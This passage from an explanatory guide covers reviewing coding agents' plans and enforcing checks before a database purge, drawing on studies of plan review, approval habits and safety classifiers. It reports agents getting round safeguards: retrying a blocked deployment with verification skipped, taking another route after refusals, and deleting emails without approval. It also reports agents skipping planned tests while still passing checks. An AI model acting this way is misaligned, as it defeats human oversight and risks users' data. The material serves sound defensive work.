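Time pressure matters more. Siddique says it also affects the human stage of human-first work, but the formula omits this effect. The paper suggests a factor of 0.6 for model-first work and 0.85 for independent lists, where managers can more easily see why people need the time. The results of applying these factors to one person are below.

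| Human coverage after time pressure | Model-first | Human-first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reduction in either workflow | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| × 0.6 in model-first, × 0.85 in human-first | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| × 0.6 in both | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The human-first workflow loses its advantage if managers cut its time as much as they cut the time for reviewing an AI's list. A company that adopts the workflow but allows only ten minutes for it may gain very little.

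The assumed human coverage of 0.85 is also generous. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which software inspections found an average of 57% of the defects in code and design documents. If H is 0.57 and everything else stays as in the example, human-first work scores 0.71 and model-first 0.67. The hospital teams that Potts and colleagues studied may have found only about 35% of the risks. At that level, human-first scores 0.56 and model-first 0.66. Independent lists by one person and an AI score 0.77 and 0.72 in these two cases, more than either alternative. They are the safer choice for a team that doesn't know what share of the hazards its people find, which is probably most teams.

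A better AI also changes the ranking. With Siddique's other values unchanged, model-first overtakes human-first once the AI alone covers about 91% of the hazards, or about 82% if time pressure cuts human coverage in human-first work by 15%. But an AI's coverage depends on what it can read. The guesthouse company's agent could not have listed more than seven of the nine known hazards (78%) from the repository alone, however capable it was.

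Finally, seeing the model's list first may reduce what people find themselves by less than Siddique assumes. In the code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from GPT-4's review still raised about 61% as many issues of their own as unaided developers did. Using 0.61 in place of 0.168 raises the result for model-first work to 0.76, or to 0.83 without the cut in time. The comparison is rough because many of those issues were minor, but it shows how much the result can depend on one unmeasured number.

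The model does help show how much the merging procedure could improve the result. Siddique assumes that in human-first work, people reject 30% of the real hazards that only the AI found. If they kept all of them, as the third merging step requires, the result would rise from 0.90 to 0.92. If the AI also wrote its list before reading theirs, the result would reach 0.95. Shared blind spots would lower both figures, but the two changes are easy to make and don't require a better AI.

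### Counting what nobody found

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch another sample. If half of the second sample has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population. Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs brought the method to software inspection in 1992 by treating each inspector's list of defects as a catch.

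The agent listed seven hazards, and the people had independently listed four of those. If the agent's seven are a fair sample of all the hazards, the people cover about four sevenths of the total. Their six hazards would then be four sevenths of 10.5:

`6 × 7 / 4 = 10.5`

The company knows of nine, so one or two are missing. El-Emam and Laitenberger get the same result from a two-by-two table. The people found two hazards that the agent missed, the agent found three that the people missed, and four are on both lists. If the two searches are independent, the estimated number that both missed is 2 × 3 / 4 = 1.5. The statistician Chapman's variant works better with small numbers. It adds one to each list's total and to the overlap, then subtracts one at the end, which gives 7 × 8 / 5 − 1 = 10.2 hazards in total.

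Potts and colleagues used overlap in the same way to reach their estimate of 190 hospital risks. The method needs no past data and takes a minute, but it performs poorly with only two lists.

Eick and colleagues could not test their estimates, since nobody knew how many defects their 13 documents contained. Inspectors found the estimates plausible, which is weak support. Briand and colleagues ran a better test on documents with 15 to 29 known defects, which professionals at a NASA centre had inspected. They tried every possible pair of inspectors. The formula above fell short of the true number by a median of 45%, and two other leading estimators by 36% and 52%. Briand and colleagues concluded that no estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

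If the guesthouse estimate were also 45% too low, the real total would be about 19 hazards, and the company would know of fewer than half. Briand and colleagues tried correcting every estimate in this way. For pairs of inspectors, the correction brought the typical error close to zero but roughly tripled the variance of the estimates. The estimates for some documents were still far too low and others far too high, and the company can't tell which way its own corrected estimate would be wrong.

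El-Emam and Laitenberger are more favourable. For each of 48 situations, they simulated 1,000 two-person inspections of a document with 30 defects, and checked whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting it again. Chapman's version usually did better than the normal practice of never inspecting again. But it was often right less than 70% of the time, and the test was whether inspectors had found at least 57% or 70% of the defects. That standard is a poor one for a purge, where a single remaining hazard can destroy the database, though it may be reasonable for ordinary bugs.

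### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. But some are obvious, and both sides find those, so the overlap is large and the lists look nearly complete. In one of El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations, two highly capable inspectors looked for 30 defects, 20 of which were very hard to detect. On average the pair found about 12, and the typical estimate of the total was 14. They would have thought they were almost finished when about 18 defects remained. When all 30 defects were easy to detect, the typical estimate was exactly right.

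In the extreme case, both sides have the same blind spot. If the contractor had never replied and the agent had trusted the "staging" label, the shared password would be on neither list. The overlap couldn't reveal it, because the overlap contains only hazards that both sides could see. Takamatsu and colleagues make the same point about code that text searches can't detect. If no search can find a piece of code, no calculation from the search results can count it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found that the estimates come out too low because real inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions.

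The estimate is worthless if either side reads the other's list before writing its own. Suppose the people had read the agent's seven hazards, agreed with all of them and added the location of the backups, but the founder had never thought of the legal hold. Their list would have eight entries, seven of them shared with the agent's, so the estimated total would be 8 × 7 / 7 = 8, implying that nothing was missing. This happens whenever one list contains all of the other, however many hazards there really are. The more strongly people anchor on the agent's list, the more complete the result appears. The same applies when the agent reads the people's list, so the calculation can use only the list it wrote beforehand.

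### Errors in the other direction

People and agents also look in different places, which can make the estimate too high. Takamatsu and colleagues found that a simple text search detected 97% of uses within a file but only 16% of uses across files, and they recommend a separate estimate for each kind. The company can try this by separating the hazards that leave some sign in the repository from those that don't. Seven of the nine leave a sign. The people listed four of those and the agent listed all seven, so the estimate is 4 × 7 / 4 = 7, with none missing. Only the people listed the other two, so there is no overlap, and the formula gives no estimate because it divides by zero.

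The extra 1.5 hazards therefore came from mixing two kinds of hazard that the agent had very different chances of finding. Separating them leaves the company with no estimate for hazards outside the repository, where it knows least about what it might be missing, so the list may still be incomplete.

False entries also inflate the estimated total, because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. If a developer showed that every deployment restarts the background workers, that entry would come off the agent's list and the estimate would fall to 6 × 6 / 4 = 9, of which the company knows eight. The team should settle the open entries before calculating the estimate. Otherwise, an agent that pads its list with speculation will make it seem that many hazards are still missing.

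With such short lists, a single matching decision also has a large effect on the estimate. If the person merging the lists decided that the two finance entries described different hazards, there would be three matches and the estimate would be 14. With five matches, it would be 8.4. No team should change its plans because of an estimate this sensitive to one decision.

A small overlap is still a useful warning. If the lists had shared only one hazard, there would be good reason to suspect that both had missed many others, and to ask another person or model for a list. A large overlap is much less informative because it can come from thorough work, easy hazards or copying, and it is never a good reason to stop looking.

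More lists would in principle improve the estimate. Keeping the four people's separate notes from the meeting would give five lists, counting the agent's, which is more than the minimum of four that Briand and colleagues suggest. But El-Emam and Laitenberger advise against estimating from inspectors who look for different kinds of defects, and the company chose its four people for their different knowledge. It should keep choosing people this way, even though this makes the estimate less reliable.

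## Reviewing and approving the plan

The guesthouse company now has nine hazards on one list, but the agent will work from a plan. Someone has to add the hazards to that plan, check that none is missing, and decide whether to let the agent start.

### From a hazard to a plan entry

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, an editor extension that replaces the usual chat-style plan with a structured document stored in the repository. They designed it for ordinary features, but its format suits hazards well. The plan opens with the expected result, what is out of scope, and which code, documents and outside systems the agent inspected or couldn't reach. The parts that most need a reviewer's attention take three forms:

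- An assumption is something the plan relies on. The agent labels it as resting on a named file, an outside source, a later check, or nothing at all. If the repository doesn't support it, the agent must link it to a check or state what happens if it is false.
- A decision gives the chosen approach, the reason for it and the alternatives the agent rejected.
- An acceptance criterion has a yes-or-no answer. Some criteria name a command and its expected result, so the agent can check them. Others need a person's judgment, and the agent can't mark those as met.

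Most of the company's hazards need all three. Five of the nine might look like this:

| Hazard | Assumption and evidence | Decision | Acceptance criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared password | The staging login can't open production. The contractor has said that it can. | Change the production password before any other step. | A developer tries the old login on production and it fails. |
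| Legal hold | The founder has named every account the letter covers. No evidence yet. | Leave those accounts out of the purge. | No account on the founder's list is on the purge list. |
| Cascade rule | Deleting an account deletes its bookings. The table definitions show this. | Copy the bookings to an archive first. Rejected: removing the rule, because other features rely on it. | The archive contains every booking that belongs to an account on the purge list. |
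| Backups | A copy exists outside the production volume. No evidence yet. | Make a copy with another provider. | A developer restores the copy and finds yesterday's bookings in it. |
| Sample-data script | The tests use a temporary database. Nobody has checked the configuration. | Create a temporary database for the tests. | The configuration names that database and no other. |

Waypoint puts its criteria at the end of each phase of work. That suits a new feature, but a check after a purge comes too late to prevent any loss. The company's checks therefore need their own phase before the agent deletes anything.

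Open questions need similar care, because an agent can easily turn one into an assumption to finish the plan. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a review before execution in which an unresolved choice with serious consequences becomes a question to the user, and any work that depends on the answer waits. Under that rule, the agent could change the test configuration today but couldn't purge any accounts until the founder had gone through the letter.

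### How people read plans

Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, nine from large companies and one student. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them, or approved them without scrutiny. One read at most a page before accepting. Another spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the change or expected to inspect the result later.

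For most changes this is a reasonable way to save time. It doesn't work for a purge, because the data is gone by the time anyone inspects the result. Habits formed on harmless changes can also carry over to dangerous ones. One interviewee said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

People also tended to check whether the agent had understood the request, which is easier than checking whether the plan would work. One agent proposed a dependency that a network constraint made impossible. The constraint was documented only deep in another team's wiki, so comparing the plan with the request would not have exposed the problem.

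Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, about how they supervise agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched much of its work. Several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent would do. "I just look at the plan," one said, adding, "I don't care what it does in between." For someone who works this way, approving the plan is the last chance to stop a purge, and it matters a great deal whether agents do what their plans say.

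### Sixteen developers and two kinds of plan

Felder and colleagues tested Waypoint with 16 developers, most of whom had five years' experience or less. Each planned two features for an unfamiliar open-source bookmark manager: a trash folder for restoring deleted bookmarks, and manual ordering of lists. They used Waypoint for one feature and the built-in plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. The developers stopped once they accepted a plan, and agents then implemented all 32 plans without human help.

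The agent wrote the first plan in both conditions, so the study can't show whether people would have done better by listing hazards before they saw a plan.

The developers made more requests with Waypoint, and different ones:

| What the developer asked for or did | Waypoint | Built-in plan mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests, acceptance criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
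| Clarification | 17 | 11 |
| More detail | 8 | 3 |
| A particular way of building something | 6 | 7 |
| Changes to the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Instructions about the agent or session | 2 | 8 |
| Explicit approval of part of the plan | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 54 |

The rise in requests for tests and evidence is the most relevant result here, because such requests turn a hazard into something the agent has to check. But the developers made no requests of any kind in 7 of the 32 sessions.

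Review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 with the built-in modes, including the time the agent spent revising. About ten extra minutes is little time to spend before a purge but a lot for a small bug fix, and one participant said they would go back to the faster mode for small fixes.

It is less clear whether the developers understood the Waypoint plans better. Fifteen of the 16 said they did, and on average they were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan without further changes (3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38). But their scores on a three-question quiz, answered from memory, did not differ significantly between the two conditions. A quiz this short could easily miss a modest improvement, and two of its questions were about the repository in general. Still, the developers were more willing to approve the plans without any measured gain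 in understanding, which is worrying when the plan deletes data.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports something similar from a study of an agent that operates a computer. An interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. People still have to check the assumptions an agent lists, even though listing them makes this easier.

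Waypoint treats every assumption as accepted unless the reviewer rejects it, because a long series of required confirmations could become another set of prompts that people accept without reading. That seems right for most assumptions. But a few could let the agent cause a permanent loss if they are wrong, and a reviewer's silence is poor evidence that anyone has read them. Requiring a person's name and the result of the check beside each of those would be safer.

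### Whether the agent follows the plan

The researchers traced 51 of the developers' requests from the accepted plans into the finished work. The agents followed 31 of 33 requests with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with the built-in modes. Six of the seven requests they didn't follow with the built-in modes were for planned tests, final checks, or delivering the work in stages. A plan for a purge depends on similar commitments, such as restoring a backup before deleting anything.

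The plan format may not be the only cause of the gap. The two sets of requests differed in size and kind, and Waypoint also instructed the agent to record evidence for each criterion as it worked. Still, 11 out of 18 is too poor a record to treat a plan as a reliable description of what will happen.

Test results would not have revealed the difference. All 32 implementations passed every test of the requested behaviour, as did 16 more that agents produced without a plan. One of the 32 passed even though the agent had stopped after the server code and left out the planned web and mobile changes.

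Waypoint's plans contained 210 acceptance criteria, 49 of which needed a person's judgment. Nobody supervised the implementations, so the agents continued with those 49 unchecked. In the guesthouse company's plan, restoring the backup would be one such criterion, so the plan has to say that the agent stops there and waits for a person.

### Busy reviewers who miss the defect

A reviewer can work hard on a plan and still learn little about whether it is safe. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning it passed the checks but broke a requirement. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

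Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The tasks involved coding defects in short functions rather than deletions, and one participant said they felt low-stakes and not worth more effort. People might take more care over a purge, although some of the evidence they need would be outside the code.

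In 65 of the 71 misses, participants went beyond the required check, but in 23 of them they did only something generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

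Participants examined a risk specific to the task in 40 cases and fixed the defect in 26 of them. They fixed the defect in only 2 of the other 31 cases. Of the 14 participants who examined a specific risk but did not fix the defect, five examined the wrong risk, five produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant, and four recognised the defect but left it in place.

The study is a good argument for reviewing a plan with the hazard list open. Many participants failed because they never worked out what to test, and a named hazard largely settles that. A reviewer can look up the answer to "Is any account on the founder's list also on the purge list?", whereas "Is this plan safe?" is much like asking an agent to check its code. However, the study was not an experiment on checking methods, and the participants who thought of the right test may simply have been better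 programmers. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, compared with 57% for advanced programmers.

Participants also improved with practice. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but these were better targeted.

It is unclear how long such alertness lasts. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This result is suggestive at most, because the second group had only six people, and participants who had already met a visible failure did no better overall than those who had not (40% compared with 39%). If it does hold, a reviewer who reaches the purge on page four, after a dozen sound steps, is less likely to question it than one who reads that step first,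 which takes no extra time.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Many developers are used to protecting a system by reading code. But a destructive command may leave no trace in the code, and being good at reviewing code doesn't seem to carry over to reviewing an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, which was not a significant difference.

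The 61% needs careful interpretation because it is self-reported, one type of action is enough for a person to count, and quick approval can be reasonable when the action is familiar. The figures for single types were lower, from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. Careful code review did little to predict careful approval, which is a more useful finding than the 61%.

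In the survey, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, less often approved destructive commands without close review. The survey can't show why, but a diff gives people something concrete to look at, and a plan could too if it listed the accounts the agent will delete.

Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who hand over more work also hear about more of these problems. Still, a team shouldn't expect people to read plans more closely because they've been told about the Replit incident.

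In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about agents' permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time, which fits a reported approval rate of 93% for permission prompts in Claude Code. Deadlines also made people less careful. One interviewee said "I'm not going to read anything" when they had three hours to deliver.

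More encouragingly, 77% said they took extra care with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. But that helps only when a request looks dangerous. "Run the tests" looks safe, yet at the guesthouse company it could empty a database. Plan review is the time to catch this, because the reviewer can compare the steps with the hazard list while no request is pending.

Salerno and colleagues' interviews also suggest how to word a decision in the plan. One practitioner refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusal. "Do not run the purge script on production" leaves other routes open in the same way, so the plan should state what the company wants: "Nothing in this change may connect to production."

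### Spending attention where a mistake is permanent

Reviewers can't give every line of a long plan the same care, and agents make it hard to choose which lines need the most. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, held workshops with 17 practitioners on reviewing large changes written by models. They concluded that reviewers can't match their effort to the risk because an agent presents its strongest and weakest work with equal confidence. Their proposed tool gives an overview, marks risky files and lines, then splits the change into small pieces. Of 43 practitioners who watched a video demonstration, 63% expected the tool to reduce their effort. Those are only opinions about a video, but the paper's explanation of why reviewers struggle is convincing.

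Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission requests should show whether an action can be undone and how. A database plan could include the same information for each step, along with whether anyone has tested the undo. This would be more reliable than asking the model to rate each risk, which models did badly in SAFARI. A reviewer could check that the undo was tested by asking for the restored copy of the database.

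Some interviewees set different limits on agents. One said that when an agent proposes deleting something, they ask it why, and if the reason is good they prefer to delete it themselves. This is a sensible option for a single purge. The agent can prepare the list of accounts and the command for a developer to run. The developer still has to know about the cascade rule and the shared password, because those hazards are just as dangerous when a person runs the command.

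### Reading the guesthouse plan

Suppose the agent returns a four-page plan with 14 steps, and one of the developers has half an hour to review it. She starts with the steps that can't be undone. The agent has marked two steps as irreversible, dropping the column and purging the accounts.

For each of the nine hazards, she then asks which step could trigger it and what in the plan would prevent that. The plan guards well against eight of them. The ninth, the sample-data script, also has an acceptance criterion, but the agent plans to run the tests in step 4 and not give them a temporary database until step 9. Step 4 could therefore empty whichever database the configuration currently names, which makes it a third irreversible step, though the agent had marked it as safe. Moving one line of the plan, so that the temporary database is set up before the tests run, fixes this.

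Two of the entries are not really hers to judge. She sends the legal hold to the founder and the finance export to the finance colleague. Each can check a few lines without reading the other three pages. Felder and colleagues studied one reviewer at a time, but they suggest that future tools could send decisions to specialists.

Next she reads the statement of what the agent couldn't inspect, which names the founder's letter, the finance spreadsheet and the hosting account. People have already looked at the letter and the spreadsheet, but nobody has opened the hosting account's settings since planning began. The other developer logs in and finds that the provider keeps each backup for only seven days. If the purge removed the wrong records and nobody noticed for a week, the backups would no longer contain them. This is a tenth hazard, which neither the people nor the agent had listed.

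She sends the plan back with both corrections. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they have to review everything again after each round of fixes, because an agent may change things nobody asked it to. Comparing the two versions line by line reduces that work, but she should still go through the ten hazards again, since a small change in the order of steps was enough to make one of them dangerous. Felder and colleagues recommend asking for approval again whenever a plan's scope, assumptions or evidence change.

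Her approval covers only the staging run. Next week the company intends to run the same script in production, where the accounts belong to real customers and the new password will no longer protect them from the purge. That run therefore needs its own plan and review.

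## Turning listed hazards into checks that run before a command

In its plan for the production run, the guesthouse company will tell the agent to leave out the accounts under legal hold. That instruction can't stop a command by itself, so the company needs something that checks the agent's commands against it before they take effect.

### Where most of the losses get through

Some invented numbers show how much this last step can matter. Suppose the merged list names 90% of the hazards that would cause a loss, 95% of those are still in the plan when the agent acts, and the company's checks stop 60% of those:

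`0.90 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.51`

The company would prevent 51% of the losses. Raising coverage to 0.95 would increase that to 54%, while raising enforcement to 0.95 without changing the list would increase it to 81%.

Better enforcement makes the bigger difference here because enforcement has the most room to improve. A team like the hospital pharmacists, whose lists may have covered little more than a third of the risks, would gain more from a better list. The three shares can also affect each other. For example, listing "Something in finance may break" as a hazard adds to coverage, but nobody can write a check for it.

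The 0.95 in the middle is optimistic if the hazards exist only in the agent's conversation. When a session gets long, the harness compacts it, usually by replacing the conversation with a model-written summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) found that the first summary dropped about one of the three rules in a set of programming tasks, and that about two were missing by the tenth. Most hazards lead to instructions about what to avoid, and in real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

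Asking for a better summary may not be enough. According to *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), when the prompt told the model to keep safety rules, 53% of them survived one compaction and 10% survived five. With 0.53 in place of 0.95, the company would prevent only 29% of the losses. Saving the plan as a file helps, because the agent can reread it. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues stored users' constraints separately and added them back after the summary, which kept over 90% of them, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary summaries.

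### A sentence in the agent's instructions

The easiest way to enforce a rule is to write it, for example "Never delete an account under legal hold", in the instructions file that an agent loads at the start of a session, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. This is also the weakest form of enforcement, because it relies on the same agent that might make the mistake.

Keeping the sentence in the agent's context doesn't solve this. In one experiment, Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until the user approved. It deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, it still did so in 13. Forgetting can't explain those 13 failures, though the agent ran on an older open model and newer ones may do better.

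Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 2,053 written instructions against changes that agents had made in real projects. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the changes it applied to. But few instructions were near that average, since agents followed 54% of the instructions every time and 37% never.

Part of that split comes from limited data, since a quarter of the instructions applied to only one change. But among instructions with at least five applicable changes, 86% were still at one extreme or the other. The measurements are also rough, because model-written scripts did the checking, and only 71.3% of the 94 scripts that one of the researchers inspected tested what the instruction asked for. Most of the instructions concerned coding style, tests or documentation. Running a banned command often leaves no trace in the finished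 code, so the study can't show how often agents obey such bans.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) compared written rules with executable checks. The tool turns each sentence in an instruction file into a small program. To control the command `npm`, for example, it puts a script with the same name where the shell looks first. That script either blocks the command and gives a reason, or passes it to the real `npm`.

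On 300 bug-fixing tasks, the agent's final work broke none of the rules in 67.0% of cases when it had only the text of the rules, and in 88.3% when it also had the checks. None of the remaining violations involved commands. The rate fell to 50.3% when a second model read the rules and sent written feedback. The comparison favours the checks somewhat, because Sharma used the same checks to count the violations. In a sample of violations that the checks flagged in existing code, 17% were false alarms.

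This method works only on commands that the script intercepts. If the guesthouse company intercepted its database's command-line program, a purge script that connects to the database through a software library would still run unchecked.

### Four checks for the legal hold

The legal hold shows what the stronger forms look like. For the production run, the company could use any of these:

| Form | What the company sets up | How it can fail |
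| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | Before the purge, a script compares the accounts it will delete with the founder's list and stops if any account is on both. | The founder's list is incomplete, or something other than the purge deletes accounts. |
| Restricted credential | The agent gets a database login that has no permission to delete the held accounts. | The agent finds another login with wider permissions. |
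| Backup test | A script restores last night's backup to a separate database and lets the purge start only if every held account is there. | The backup expires before anyone notices a loss. |
| Required confirmation | The founder reads the names of the accounts that the purge will delete, then types how many there are. | The founder confirms without reading. |

The restricted credential is probably the strongest protection against accidental deletion. The database blocks the deletion whether it comes from the purge, a test run or an unexpected command. But the credential must also lack permission to empty or drop the whole table, or the script that loads sample data could still remove the held accounts. It also protects little if a credential with broader permissions is accessible, as the token was at PocketOS.

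Taking an ability away from an agent is more reliable than telling the agent not to use it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) applies this to planning in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. OpenDev's planner has no tools for writing files, so it can't change the code even if it ignores its instructions. OpenDev also lets users add scripts that run before a tool call and can block it. A team could put the comparison with the founder's list in one of these scripts.

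The backup test doesn't prevent deletions, but it is the only one of the four that also helps with hazards missing from the list. So it is worth doing before any purge, even if the company has set up the other three.

Whichever form the company chooses, the agent should not be able to edit or skip the check. An agent trying to finish its task can easily treat a failed check as another bug to fix. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, in which a check stopped a deployment and the agent retried with an option that skipped verification.

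### Giving a rule examples

A script can check some rules exactly, for example by comparing two lists of accounts. Other rules, such as "block anything that permanently deletes data", need judgment because many different commands do that and many harmless ones look similar. Products that enforce such rules often use a model to classify each command.

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested how the wording of such rules affects how well classifiers apply them. Most of the classifiers were decision models, which read a proposed action and return a probability for each rule without writing any text. The test used 1,108 invented tool calls and 23 rules that block an action or refer it to the user. When each rule was one sentence long, the eight leading classifiers caught 85% to 90% of the hazards but also interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions.

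Small error rates add up when many rules apply to every action. If each of 23 rules wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless actions, and their errors were independent, 44% of harmless actions would trigger at least one rule. The real figures were lower because the errors overlapped. Even a 12% interruption rate would prompt people often enough that they could get into the habit of approving without reading.

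Beno then had a model add to each rule examples of actions it covers and similar actions it doesn't. The rule on permanent deletion, for instance, covers emptying a file and deleting temporary folders, but not moving a file to the trash, doing a dry run, or writing a deletion command in a note. With these examples, a classifier named Jev 1.14 caught 98.2% of the hazards, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. On a smaller set of new scenarios, it caught 95.6% of the hazards, up from 84.6%, and interrupted 6.7% of harmless actions, down from 25.0%.

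The strongest classifiers did about as well when the examples described operations without naming commands. They evidently knew what the commands do, and needed to learn which operations the rule covers. A small company can therefore describe those operations in ordinary words without listing every command that might perform them.

There are good reasons to discount the exact figures. The tool calls are synthetic, and models wrote the labels that decided which answers were correct. Those labels followed a detailed rulebook, which the models that wrote the examples had also read. Some of the "misses" with one-sentence rules may therefore have been reasonable readings of a vague sentence. Beno's company also sells this kind of gate. But the main finding, that a rule works better when it says what it excludes, is plausible and cheap to apply. For the legal hold, the rule might read:

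The check applies to any action that deletes or alters an account on the founder's hold list, or that account's bookings. This includes purging a list that includes a held account, emptying the accounts table, and restoring an older backup over the live database. It does not apply to reading a held account, a dry run that only prints what it would delete, or purging accounts not on the hold list.

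The classifier can apply this rule only if it receives the hold list and the list of accounts to purge along with the command, because `run purge.py` contains neither list.

### Who should write the rule

The founder should decide what the rule protects, since she has the lawyer's letter and knows the consequences of breaking it. She doesn't have to write the check herself, and a model will probably list more borderline commands than she would. In Beno's test, examples written by either of two models improved nearly all the classifiers.

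A model shouldn't make the final decision, though. In the faulty scripts that Voria and colleagues found, the most common fault was to treat an example in the instruction as if it were the whole rule. If the letter named one account to illustrate what the hold covers, a script with the same fault would protect that account and delete the others.

People also write poor rules when they mainly want fewer interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of those rules allowed any Python or Node script, which amounts to allowing almost any command.

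It therefore makes sense for the founder to state what must not happen and for the model to draft the check and the examples. The founder then reads the examples, and a developer reads the code. Reading the examples takes a minute and needs no technical knowledge. If an example is unclear, blocking the action until the founder decides is safer. Sharma treats ambiguous instructions the same way, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers until someone makes the rule more precise. This causes extra interruptions, but they seem acceptable before a purge.

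### Claude Code's auto mode

Many developers already have a general-purpose gate in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier decides whether a command may run so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic introduced the mode in March 2026 and made it generally available in July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August it became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans.

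Anthropic built the classifier after finding that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Reading files and editing code inside the project need no check, but most shell commands go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool outputs. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower review then determines whether to block it.

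The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" is asking the agent to tidy a proposed code change, and hasn't mentioned overwriting the shared history.

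A team with a hazard list should make its request as precise as its plan. "Purge the inactive accounts" could look like consent to delete inactive accounts under legal hold too. According to Anthropic, the classifier also doesn't receive the contents of files the agent reads, so it may miss a hazard that appears only in such a file. The company should put the legal hold in both the request and the classifier's block rules, which users can edit.

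Newer figures from Anthropic favour the classifier more. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt in each session was replaced with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode stopped 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had little to lose because they were working on a test project, so developers might be more careful with their own databases. Still, the drop over a session suggests that a required confirmation works best when it is rare.

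Users now approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them. A rejection may just be a request for changes, so it doesn't prove that the user read the plan carefully. But the difference suggests that people are more willing to object to a whole plan than to one more command in a long series, which is a good reason to agree on the hazards during planning.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic sells the product, but it still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production, which would include the guesthouse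 purge.

### Running the command on a copy first

A classifier that reads only the command has no way to know what a project's own scripts do. `make migrate` looks the same whether it adds a column or drops three tables. Caper, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, developed, runs the command before deciding whether to allow it:

1. It takes a snapshot of the sandbox, an isolated container with no network access in which the agent works.
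2. It runs the command there and holds back the output.
3. It compares the files before and after, and writes a short report of what changed, which sensitive files the command read and which connections it attempted.
4. A separate model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If that model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and passes the output to the agent. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

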